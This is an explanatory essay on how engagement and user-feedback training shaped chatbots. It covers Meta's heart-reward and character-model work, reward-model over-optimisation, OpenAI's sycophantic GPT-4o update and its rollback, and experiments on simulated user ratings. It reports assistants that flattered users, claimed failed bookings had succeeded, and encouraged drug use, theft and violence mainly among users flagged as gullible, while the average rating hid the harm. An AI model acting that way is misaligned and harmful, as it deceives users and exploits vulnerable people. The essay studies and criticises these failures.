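The introduction to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* claims up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The paper's results seem to contradict this. The version with 28% more hearts scored 16% below the baseline on helpfulness, and the moderate version scored 4% below it. Later in the paper, the researchers acknowledge that both helpfulness and safety got worse.

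The percentages are hard to interpret because this kind of score has no natural zero. The differences are more informative because the helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers under the Bradley–Terry model, which converts score differences into win probabilities. A gap of 0.25 means an average answer from the aggressive version would win about 44% of comparisons with an average baseline answer, while the figure for the moderate version is about 48%. So the moderate version nearly maintains helpfulness, but the aggressive version is noticeably less helpful.

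The researchers generally found that hearts and helpfulness went together, so the aggressive version's lower helpfulness score is a little surprising. They attribute it to a limited training budget, in which more training on hearts left less for the other objectives. The baseline was also trained for helpfulness, and the paper doesn't report the starting model's score, so the aggressive version may have become less helpful than it was at the start, or it may only have improved less than the baseline did. Needless goodbyes and missing follow-up questions could also have lowered the score directly.

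The share of prompts that led to a safety violation rose from 11.4% to 12.8% in the moderate version and 12.7% in the aggressive one, so tripling the weight on hearts didn't increase violations further. One would expect a rise from a reward model that gives refusals low scores, but without the number of test prompts it is hard to tell how much of it is noise. False refusals, where the model turns down a harmless request, fell slightly in both versions.

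### Cheerfulness and accuracy

The heart reward strengthened the chatbot's default friendliness, even though nobody instructed the models to be bubbly. The paper doesn't show how much more positive they became, because it gives no numbers for the sentiment classifier or the exclamation marks. The 28% is an increase in hearts, and either a small or a large change in tone could have produced it.

Meta did not test whether the models also became more sycophantic, and the reward model's weakness on facts doesn't settle the question. If its scores were unrelated to accuracy, then under the formula for the ideal result of training, the heart reward would not change accuracy. But users seem to heart factual answers they believe are correct, which may include answers that match their own mistakes. A reward model that can't distinguish those answers from correct ones would pass the users' preference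 for them on to the chatbot.

However, even in the aggressive version, the helpfulness reward had more than twice the weight of the heart reward, and it may have favored accurate answers. A warmer tone also isn't evidence that a model agrees with users more. Running the three versions through a rebuttal test like SycEval would have taken little effort and been much more informative than the tone.

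The effect could also differ with another starting model. Llama 3 is no longer Meta's latest line, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the first model in a new family in April 2026.

The experiment doesn't show how far the new tone spread, either. Users in the A/B test made the same broad mix of requests that the prompts for heart training came from. Meta broke down the change in hearts by type of conversation, but not the change in tone, so we don't know whether the model became more cheerful about computer code, for example. The researchers also didn't train the heart-trained versions further to see whether the cheerfulness and goodbyes would fade.

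## Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbots

Meta ran a longer project on the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie et al., March 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind these characters. Seven came before the US launch of AI Studio, Meta's tool for making the characters, on July 29, 2024, and eight came after it (Meta, 2024). The replies became more positive and people chatted more, but the two changes mostly happened at different times. The series is unlikely to continue in this form, because in August 2026 Meta stopped people from creating new characters and began moving the existing ones to newer models.

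### The training cycle

The team started each version with recent conversations from users and internal testers. Annotators compared pairs of replies, in saved conversations or while chatting with a character. They mainly judged which reply was more engaging, but also marked replies that broke the character's instructions and rewrote some of them. The team trained its reward models on these judgements.

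The team then used rejection sampling to select replies that reached a minimum score. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on these replies, mixed with safety data, examples of tool use and Llama's own instruction-tuning data. A small round of DPO fixed urgent problems with safety and style.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote new replies to real conversations and the reward model scored them. Training included a KL penalty, but its reference model was a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints. The penalty therefore limited sudden changes more than gradual ones.

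Finally, the team ran a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one. The team then took prompts for the next cycle from conversations with the new version.

The main reward came from annotators' guesses about what users would find engaging, so it was not strictly an engagement reward. Users' actual behaviour served mostly to check whether a version had worked.

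### Breadth and depth

The A/B tests used two measures. *Engagement breadth* is the average share of days in the test week on which a user chats. Someone who chats on two of the seven days counts as 2/7, and someone who never chats counts as zero. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who chat at least once.

Depth can fall even if nobody chats less. Suppose 100 users send 20 messages each, and a new version attracts ten more people who send two each. The average drops from 20 to about 18.4, although the total rises.

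The table gives the results after launch, with approximate 95% margins of error. The last two columns show how often a reward model rated the new version's reply above the previous version's.

| Version | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) | Win rate, internal traffic (%) | Win rate, user traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| 9 | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 59.4 | 53.6 |
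| 10 | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 65.8 | 63.7 |
| 11 | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| 12 | +0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 43.7 | 70.7 |
| 13 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 57.3 | 58.8 |
| 14 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 | 57.3 | 68.1 |
| 15 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 50.3 | 55.7 |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements, which is slightly generous because both of version 8's changes are within the margin of error. That leaves six versions with at least one clear gain.

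Some of the gains had little to do with how the characters wrote. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and the team measured a 1.7% gain in breadth over a text-only version. In version 10, the model could also add pictures without being asked, which the team considered the main reason for a further 2.1% gain. Those figures match the total increase in breadth for each version.

In a test of two models trained from the same checkpoint, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest version's chats produced 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from older versions.

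### The change in tone

A judge model rated the tone of each version's replies to a set of internal prompts. According to the paper's main text, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% between versions 1 and 15, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%.

The detailed results in the appendix cover a shorter period. Positive sentiment was 47.3% in version 1, 55.6% in version 7 and 63.0% in version 8, the last version with a figure. The increase from 47.3% to 63.0% is 33.2% in relative terms, the same increase the main text gives for the whole series. The figures for preachy tone cover only version 3 (26.9%) to version 6 (18.6%).

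The measured rise in positivity ended by August 2024, before any of the clear engagement gains that followed the launch. Version 8 had the largest single jump in positivity, 7.4 percentage points, and no clear change in engagement. In small tests before the launch, versions 2 and 3 each increased engagement depth by about 3% while positivity stayed at 47%.

The account of emoji is also confusing. The main text describes a sharp rise around versions 11 and 12, then a decline after the team changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data. But in the appendix, the share of replies with an emoji fell from 27.8% in version 1 to 10.3% in version 9. It rose to 20.2% in version 10 and was 16.7% in version 12, the last version with a figure.

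The main text also gives a 238.5% change for emoji, but that exactly matches the appendix's figures for lists, which rose from 3.9% to 13.2% of replies. The main text probably gives some percentages for the wrong measures. Emoji use may still have spiked, because the appendix counts a reply with ten emoji the same as a reply with one.

The characters also began to overuse "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown". The team wrote a program to thin out such phrases in the training data, which reduced repetitive phrases in live chats by 60%.

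### Weaker mathematics and coding

Version 7 scored well below Meta's Llama 3 70B assistant on two standard tests. On MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it got 50.5% compared with 68.0%. On MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, it got 66.6% compared with 86.0%. The gaps were smaller on other tests, such as one of simpler word problems, where it got 92.3% compared with 95.1%.

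The coding scores may not be comparable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same 86.0% for a variant called MBPP EvalPlus, with no worked examples in the prompt, whereas *CharacterFlywheel* labels its row as using three examples. The two papers describe the MATH test the same way, so the drop in the MATH score is more convincing.

Even so, the gap in math scores doesn't show that engagement training made the model worse at math, because the Llama scores come from a finished assistant. If the character models started from the pretrained Llama instead, the gap is between two models that went through different assistant training.

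Mathematics scores also rose, from 35.4% in version 2 to 58.7% in version 14. Coding scores fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth. If training for engagement generally reduced ability, both scores would probably have fallen, so the mix of training data seems a likelier explanation.

These tests measure ability, so they provide little evidence about whether engagement training changed the models' default tendencies. A model can get worse at programming without becoming more agreeable, and none of the paper's measures covers whether the characters accepted users' false claims.

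### Version 12 and over-optimisation

Version 12, released in November 2024, is a clear example of over-optimisation. On user traffic, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate in the series. On internal traffic, the rate was only 43.7%. Users chatted on about as many days as before, and the amount of chatting per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards kinds of replies that the reward model scored unreliably.

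Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this process at OpenAI with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell. When they picked the best of n answers, it followed the formula

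R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here R is the improvement in the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant α describes how much true improvement the reward model gives at first, and β describes how quickly that benefit shrinks. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the improvement is gone. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

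Random error in the reward model isn't enough to produce the fall. Suppose its score equals the true quality of a reply plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of any extra score then reflects true quality, so a reply that scores four points above average is two points better. Training on that score would improve the replies by less than the score suggests, but it wouldn't make them worse. For true quality to fall, the errors must behave differently, for example by growing as replies become less like the ones that annotators compared.

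Meta's reward models became unreliable outside their training data. The one trained on comparisons up to October 18, 2024 matched annotators' choices in live chats 64.4% of the time on its newest batch of data, but only 51.0% of the time on the next batch, from November, which is barely better than chance.

Collecting more comparisons improves a model only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on improvement that grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million would raise the limit by only about 10%. The distance a model can usefully move from its starting point also grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

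Aouad and colleagues found that the rule fit closely in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. But a reward model supplied the labels, and they selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a model, so the rule may fit less well in a project like Meta's.

A KL penalty may not solve the problem either. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't improve the gold score a model reached at a given distance from its starting point.

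Meta's team chose a different stopping rule, aiming after version 12 to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. It also treated a large difference between win rates on user traffic and internal traffic as a warning.

Nie and colleagues report that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded 65%, with an 18.2% gain in depth. A second reward model, which compares two replies directly, gave rates of 64.0% for version 14 and 66.8% for version 12, so the limit may have applied to the second model's rates.

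Version 12 stands out more clearly in the difference between the two kinds of traffic, which was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. Any exact threshold is fairly arbitrary because there is only one failure to base it on.

### Why the team didn't train directly on user signals

The team also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. In a small study, these models mostly agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which versions were better. The team still judged them unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

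- Thumbs-ups, like hearts, cluster at the end of chats, where flattery is common, so a model trained on them could learn to flatter.
- Feedback arrives late. Users tend to ignore a useful clarifying question and reward the concrete answer that follows, so the signal favours long answers over questions.
- The predictions depend too much on context, such as how satisfied the user already seemed or whether the chat was romantic role-play. This was also a risk with the heart data in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

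The character team kept its user-signal models as additional scores for ranking replies in rejection sampling, so users' behaviour did have some direct influence on training. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar kind of selection on the Chai chatbot app, which used a reward model built from user interactions to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%.

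### Emoji that the reward model couldn't see

Training can strengthen a habit even when the reward model can't detect it. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, then ran reinforcement learning for 120 steps. The average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emoji per reply.

They attribute this to the conversation history. Language models tend to copy the style of earlier turns, so emoji in the training prompts can lead to emoji in the replies. Copying explains why the model used emoji at all, but it is less clear why copying alone would make emoji more than twice as common during training.

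The covariance formula suggests another possibility. Replies with emoji may also have livelier wording. If the reward model scores that wording higher, training will make both the wording and the emoji more common, even when the emoji are hidden from the reward model. Repeating the experiment with emoji-free conversations would help to separate the two explanations.

The team responded by cleaning the prompts as well as the reward model's input. It also began tracking features such as emoji, length and stock phrases, comparing preferred replies with rejected ones and checking the model after each training stage.

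### What made the characters more positive?

Engagement training may have contributed to the rise in positive sentiment, but several other causes are plausible. Annotators may have preferred positive replies, whether or not users did. The team described the rise as an improvement in conversational quality, so they had little reason to correct it.

Following instructions better could also have raised the score. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. If many characters are supposed to be warm, as the affirmation dog is, a model that follows instructions better will sound more positive. That wouldn't be a change in its default tendency, because the warmth comes from the prompt. The share of cooperative replies also rose, from 75.1% in version 3 to 91.0% in version 8, and cooperative replies probably sound more positive than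 resistant ones.

Engagement also doesn't necessarily favour a positive tone. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested different user signals on BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot. For each turn, the chatbot generated 20 candidate replies, and a classifier trained on one of the signals picked the best.

When the classifier predicted whether the user would reply, the share of the chatbot's replies that were controversial rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share that were unfriendly rose from 9% to 12.5%. When it predicted a joyful answer of at least five words, the shares fell to 8.5% and 6%. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking people may be one way to keep them talking.

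Meta changed the training data, annotation guidelines and product features between versions, so comparing the versions can't isolate the effect of engagement on tone. To do that, Meta would have needed to train character models from the same checkpoint on the same data, changing only the reward, and then compare their tone. The team did run controlled comparisons of training prompts and reinforcement learning methods, but it reported their effects on engagement, not tone.

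## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike Meta's character team, OpenAI trained directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. It added a reward based on these ratings when training an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT now praised almost anything, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

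The update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. When a reporter for Fortune (2025) asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, ChatGPT called the material "amazing" and "absolutely pivotal". *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *The New York Times*, 2025) reports that when another user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

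### One new reward among several changes

OpenAI explained the update briefly on April 29, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and more fully on May 2, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on good answers and then runs reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, such as for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Engineers test many small changes separately before combining them in one model.

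The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's first explanation described these ratings as a normal part of its training, so it had probably used them before.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It hasn't published how it weighted its rewards, but the formula for ideal training shows how changes that each seem harmless can add up to a large increase in flattery. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering before reinforcement learning, and the old rewards score them 2.5β below plain answers. Three changes each raise the score of flattering answers by 1β relative to plain ones. After training, about 2% of answers are flattering under the old rewards, 5% with any one of the changes, 13%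 with any two and 29% with all three. An engineer who tested each change alone would see only the rise from 2% to 5%.

### How much did user feedback contribute?

OpenAI knew what it had changed and could see that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, but it was less certain about the cause. In its fuller account, it gave an "early assessment" that each change may have played a part and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

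Other descriptions sound more certain. In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI's teams examined the components of the update, they found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This is plausible, since people often prefer agreement. However, OpenAI has not published an ablation (an experiment that repeats the training with one change left out), so the share of the increase due to user feedback is unknown.

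A single ablation might also be inconclusive. In the example above, the same change adds about 3 percentage points of flattery if it comes first and 16 if it comes last. To measure how the changes interacted, OpenAI would have to train versions with different combinations of them.

Also, no one has published a figure for how much more sycophantic the update was than the previous version. Even that figure wouldn't isolate the effect of engagement training, because the two versions differed in more than the new reward. Meta's experiment with heart reactions largely isolated that effect.

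### Tests before the release

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before the launch:

- Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test abilities such as mathematics and coding as well as personality and general usefulness, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
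- In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. The A/B tests were also poorly suited to finding it, because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage patterns, and preferences between answers. A model trained to get better thumbs ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether its answers have improved or only become more flattering.

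OpenAI's account of the experts' warning differs slightly from the press account. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem as sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI chose to launch because of the favourable user data.

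The same investigation reports that engagement also influenced which version of the update OpenAI released. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at the company. Engineers had built many candidates for the update, and they ran A/B tests on a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH on April 25.

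The reporting doesn't suggest that OpenAI trained the model on return rates. But choosing among finished models by return rate resembles rejection sampling, with whole models in place of single answers. If users return more often to the more flattering candidates, this selection will favour flattery even if no training reward did.

HH's success doesn't prove that flattery brought people back, though. The candidates had different training recipes, meant to improve science, coding and intuition among other things, and any of these differences could have made HH more popular.

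More flattery can make a chatbot slightly less popular. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 people in the United States make decisions such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger. Before some of the decisions, participants chatted for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. Participants rated the confidence-boosting chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only marginally significant.

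Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred endorsement to criticism, but Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with a very agreeable one. People may want some validation but dislike too much. A short chat about an assigned decision is also a poor stand-in for months of talking to ChatGPT about one's own life.

### Changes to the release process

After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some models early. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It said it would now announce even small updates and describe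 their known limitations.

OpenAI also said in its first account that it was changing how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help with answers that please users at first and disappoint them later. But if OpenAI measures satisfaction by whether people return, the change could fail, since HH reportedly did well on daily returns too.

Commercial pressure to increase usage continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The goal was a business target, and the reporters don't describe it as a training reward.

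### What the rollback shows about persistence

OpenAI first tried to fix the problem late on Sunday, April 27, by changing the *system prompt*, the instructions that a developer places before the user's conversation. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version of the model. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

The restored version, GG, dated from late March and was not a neutral baseline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

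The rollback replaced the model's new weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with old ones. This removed all the effects of the April training, however deeply it had changed the model, so the rollback provides no evidence on whether further training could have removed the sycophancy. To test that, OpenAI would have had to keep training the April version, for example without the thumbs reward, and measure its sycophancy along the way. OpenAI's two accounts describe no such experiment.

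The Sunday fix is slightly more informative. OpenAI wrote that the new system prompt was meant to mitigate much of the harm quickly, but gave no measurements, and the rollback began the next day, so we don't know how well the April version followed an instruction to flatter less.

### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores for these models in the *GPT-5 System Card* on August 7, 2025. While training GPT-5, it had scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of prompts, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

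These large reductions suggest that a reward can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. But GPT-5 was a new model, so its scores don't show what the same training would have done to the April version of GPT-4o. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the evaluation used the same scoring method as the training. If it did, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the signs of sycophancy that the method detects while still being sycophantic in less obvious ways.

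Independent tests also found an improvement, though a less clear-cut one. In August 2025, The Decoder reported on Spiral-Bench, an automated test of whether chatbots reinforce delusional thinking. GPT-5 came first with 87 points, while GPT-4o stood out for affirmations such as "You're not crazy. You're not paranoid. You're awake."

In October 2025, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues adapted that test to compare the ChatGPT website with the API, the interface that software developers use (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). A language model played users with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of model and interface, and two research assistants graded every reply. On the website, harmful behaviours such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions were three times as intense in GPT-4o as in GPT-5.

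GPT-5 still averaged nearly one point of sycophancy per turn. Graders scored each instance from 1 to 3 for strength, so this could mean a mild case in almost every reply or a severe one in nearly a third of replies. They also counted overt praise as sycophancy, so some of the score may reflect warmth.

Results also varied with the interface and the date. GPT-4o's harmful behaviours were nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website, although OpenAI offered that API model for evaluating the website's model. Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results for GPT-5 with Spiral-Bench results from August on the same 14 prompts. In August, harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones, such as challenging the user, by about ten to one. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model name was the same. The August result is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's first place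 on Spiral-Bench, but OpenAI sold several models as GPT-5, and the ranking may refer to a different one.

Conlon and Schwardmann made the most recent measurements, covering 102 models released up to September 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series. They sent each model 60 opening messages in which a user describes a decision and leans toward one option, then counted the arguments for and against that option in the first reply. Every model gave more arguments for the user's preferred option than against it. The share of supporting arguments has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year since 2024, which is indistinguishable from no change.

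This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, because the trend covers 17 companies and a model can stop flattering users while still mainly listing reasons to agree with them. It suggests that one-sided advice is a normal default tendency that predates the April update. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no sycophancy heading among its safety and alignment sections, so it is hard to extend the August 2025 comparison to OpenAI's later models.

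### Trained behaviour and system prompts

Changing the system prompt can also make a chatbot more sycophantic, without any training. The two chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment ran on the same models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and differed only in their system prompts. One prompt included an instruction to build the user's confidence, which raised the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%. In their first replies, the chatbots with this instruction were more one-sided than any of the 102 other models given the ordinary prompt.

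In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that system prompts have a more limited effect than changes in training. Perhaps a prompt can strengthen a model's existing habit more easily than it can suppress one, but neither source tests this.

The distinction became important again in March 2026, when ChatGPT users noticed *engagement bait*, in which a reply hints at something extra to keep the user talking. A reply about raking leaves might end, "There's one mistake almost everyone makes. Want to know what it is?" Some people blamed reinforcement learning. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post by a researcher about to join the AI safety group Apollo Research, describes a small test of that idea.

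The researcher ran several GPT-5 models through the API without a system prompt and asked "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often produced bait in ChatGPT. No bait appeared in 450 runs. Eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also produced none in 864 total answers to more varied questions. An automated judge flagged three of those answers, but the researcher read them and disagreed. If the 450 runs were independent, the true rate for the raking question was probably below 0.7%.

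The timing also suggested that the system prompt was the cause. The bait seemed to appear in several ChatGPT models at once, and the researcher could produce it on the website on March 16 but not on March 17. An edit to a shared prompt could easily cause such changes, but separately trained models would be unlikely to gain and lose a behavior together.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the training explanation, in which the models produce bait by default. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT's system prompt caused the bait, because the researcher didn't add that prompt to the API models to see whether the bait returned. Kirgis and colleagues found that the website and the API can differ even when OpenAI presents the models as equivalent. The researcher acknowledges that reinforcement learning may have made this behaviour easy to trigger.

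A milder habit did appear without any system prompt, which makes it a default tendency of the models. GPT-5.4 mini offered to do extra related work in 70.6% of its answers and GPT-5.4 nano in 57.0%, compared with 6.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and between 16% and 19% for the three Claude models. These offers may come from training on engagement or equally from example answers that end with an offer of help, and the test can't distinguish the two.

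## Assistants trained on the ratings of simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained assistants on ratings from language models that played the users. The study is smaller than the GPT-4o update, but it isolates the effect of user approval better because approval was the only reward. The trained assistants encouraged harmful habits and told users that failed bookings had gone through. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, an assistant learned to give it mainly to them, and standard tests missed the change.

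The study appeared in November 2024, five months before the GPT-4o update, and its largest model had 27 billion parameters. It is evidence about small models of that time, and a current assistant could respond differently.

### Four tasks and a simulated thumbs-up

The main starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained assistant with 8 billion parameters. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for four kinds of task:

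- In therapy talk, a user describes a harmful urge or habit, such as gambling, theft or outbursts of anger.
- In booking, a user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket. The booking tool always fails, and only the assistant sees the error message.
- In action advice, a user can't decide whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can improve their later ratings.
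- In politics, a user hints at an ideology and asks for the assistant's opinion.

A language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the assistant on both with KTO, which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Unlike DPO, KTO doesn't need two replies to the same prompt, so it suits the ratings that companies collect from users. The researchers repeated this until the ratings levelled off.

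The rating model's instructions largely determined which answers it rated highly. In one version of therapy talk, they said that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". For bookings, they said that the user doesn't like errors. The study can therefore show what an assistant learns when people reward bad answers, but not how often real people do so.

### What the assistants learned

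Williams and colleagues first made every user "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win the user's approval. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In therapy conversations, the assistant encouraged drug use, theft and violence. When advising users about an action, it left out the risks, and more users went ahead. In political conversations, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

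In the booking tasks, the assistant often claimed success. At other times it suggested that the user might not enjoy the trip or event, or carried on as if no error had occurred. The average rating for bookings rose from 2.9 to 8.3.

The researchers were surprised that training produced these behaviours so quickly, because the starting model rarely showed them outside action advice. A rare behaviour needs a very large reward advantage to become common, and the rating instructions probably created one. Repeated rounds would also have helped, since each round could start from slightly more encouraging answers than the last.

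Harmful behaviour also increased in three Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the result wasn't peculiar to Llama.

### When only 2% of users reward harmful advice

Most people who ask for help with an addiction probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging it. In another version of therapy talk, the researchers therefore made only a small share of users gameable, as small as 2%. The other users rated responsible advice highly. The assistant also saw notes from earlier conversations, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and described the other users as independent.

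In one example, a restaurant owner has shouted at an employee and snapped at his wife, and wants to control his anger. If he is described in the notes as open to feedback, the assistant praises him for facing the problem and suggests looking for its causes. If he is described as believing the chatbot is infallible, the assistant blames his staff and family and tells him to shout more. His message and the rest of his history are the same in both cases.

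Gameable users' ratings rose from 4.3 to 6.5, about half as much as when every user was gameable, so the targeting was probably incomplete. The other users' ratings rose slightly, from 6.8 to 7.1. If 2% of users are gameable, the overall average rises from about 6.7 to 7.1, and only about a tenth of that gain comes from the gameable users. A developer watching the average would see a modest improvement and no sign of the harm.

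The word "gullible" might have made gameable users too easy to target, so the researchers tried other cues, making half the users gameable. When the only cue was whether the user liked red or blue, the assistant learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When the users' opening messages differed subtly or not at all, the assistant had to rely on the user's next message. It then gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

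With no cue to which users are gameable, the incentive depends on how common they are. Training only on gameable users raised the assistant's ratings from them by 4.3 points but lowered its ratings from other users by 5.4 points, from 6.8 to 1.4. Giving every user this assistant's answers would raise the average rating only if more than about 55% of users were gameable. A milder shift towards approval could raise the average even if fewer users were gameable.

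### A lower bar for everyone

Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that milder shift in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on emotional-support conversations with simulated users, using each user's emotional state at the end as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these validation-seekers from 0% to 50% and, in the main experiment, hid each user's goal from the assistant.

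They tested the resulting models on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The starting model told 34% of these at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Each extra 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training raised this figure by about 3 points according to one judge model and 4 according to another. Without any validation-seekers, it stayed between 34% and 36%.

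Asking for honesty did little to stop the assistant from clearing posters who were at fault. In training runs where at least 24.6% of the simulated users were validation-seekers, the share of at-fault posters it cleared rose by 11 percentage points among those who asked it to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't.

More approval could mean that the assistant had become worse at recognising fault, or that it had become more lenient with everyone. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations with two measures:

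discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of not-at-fault posters the assistant clears, F is the share of at-fault posters it clears, and z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A lower c means the assistant is more lenient, and a lower d′ means it is less able to tell the two groups apart.

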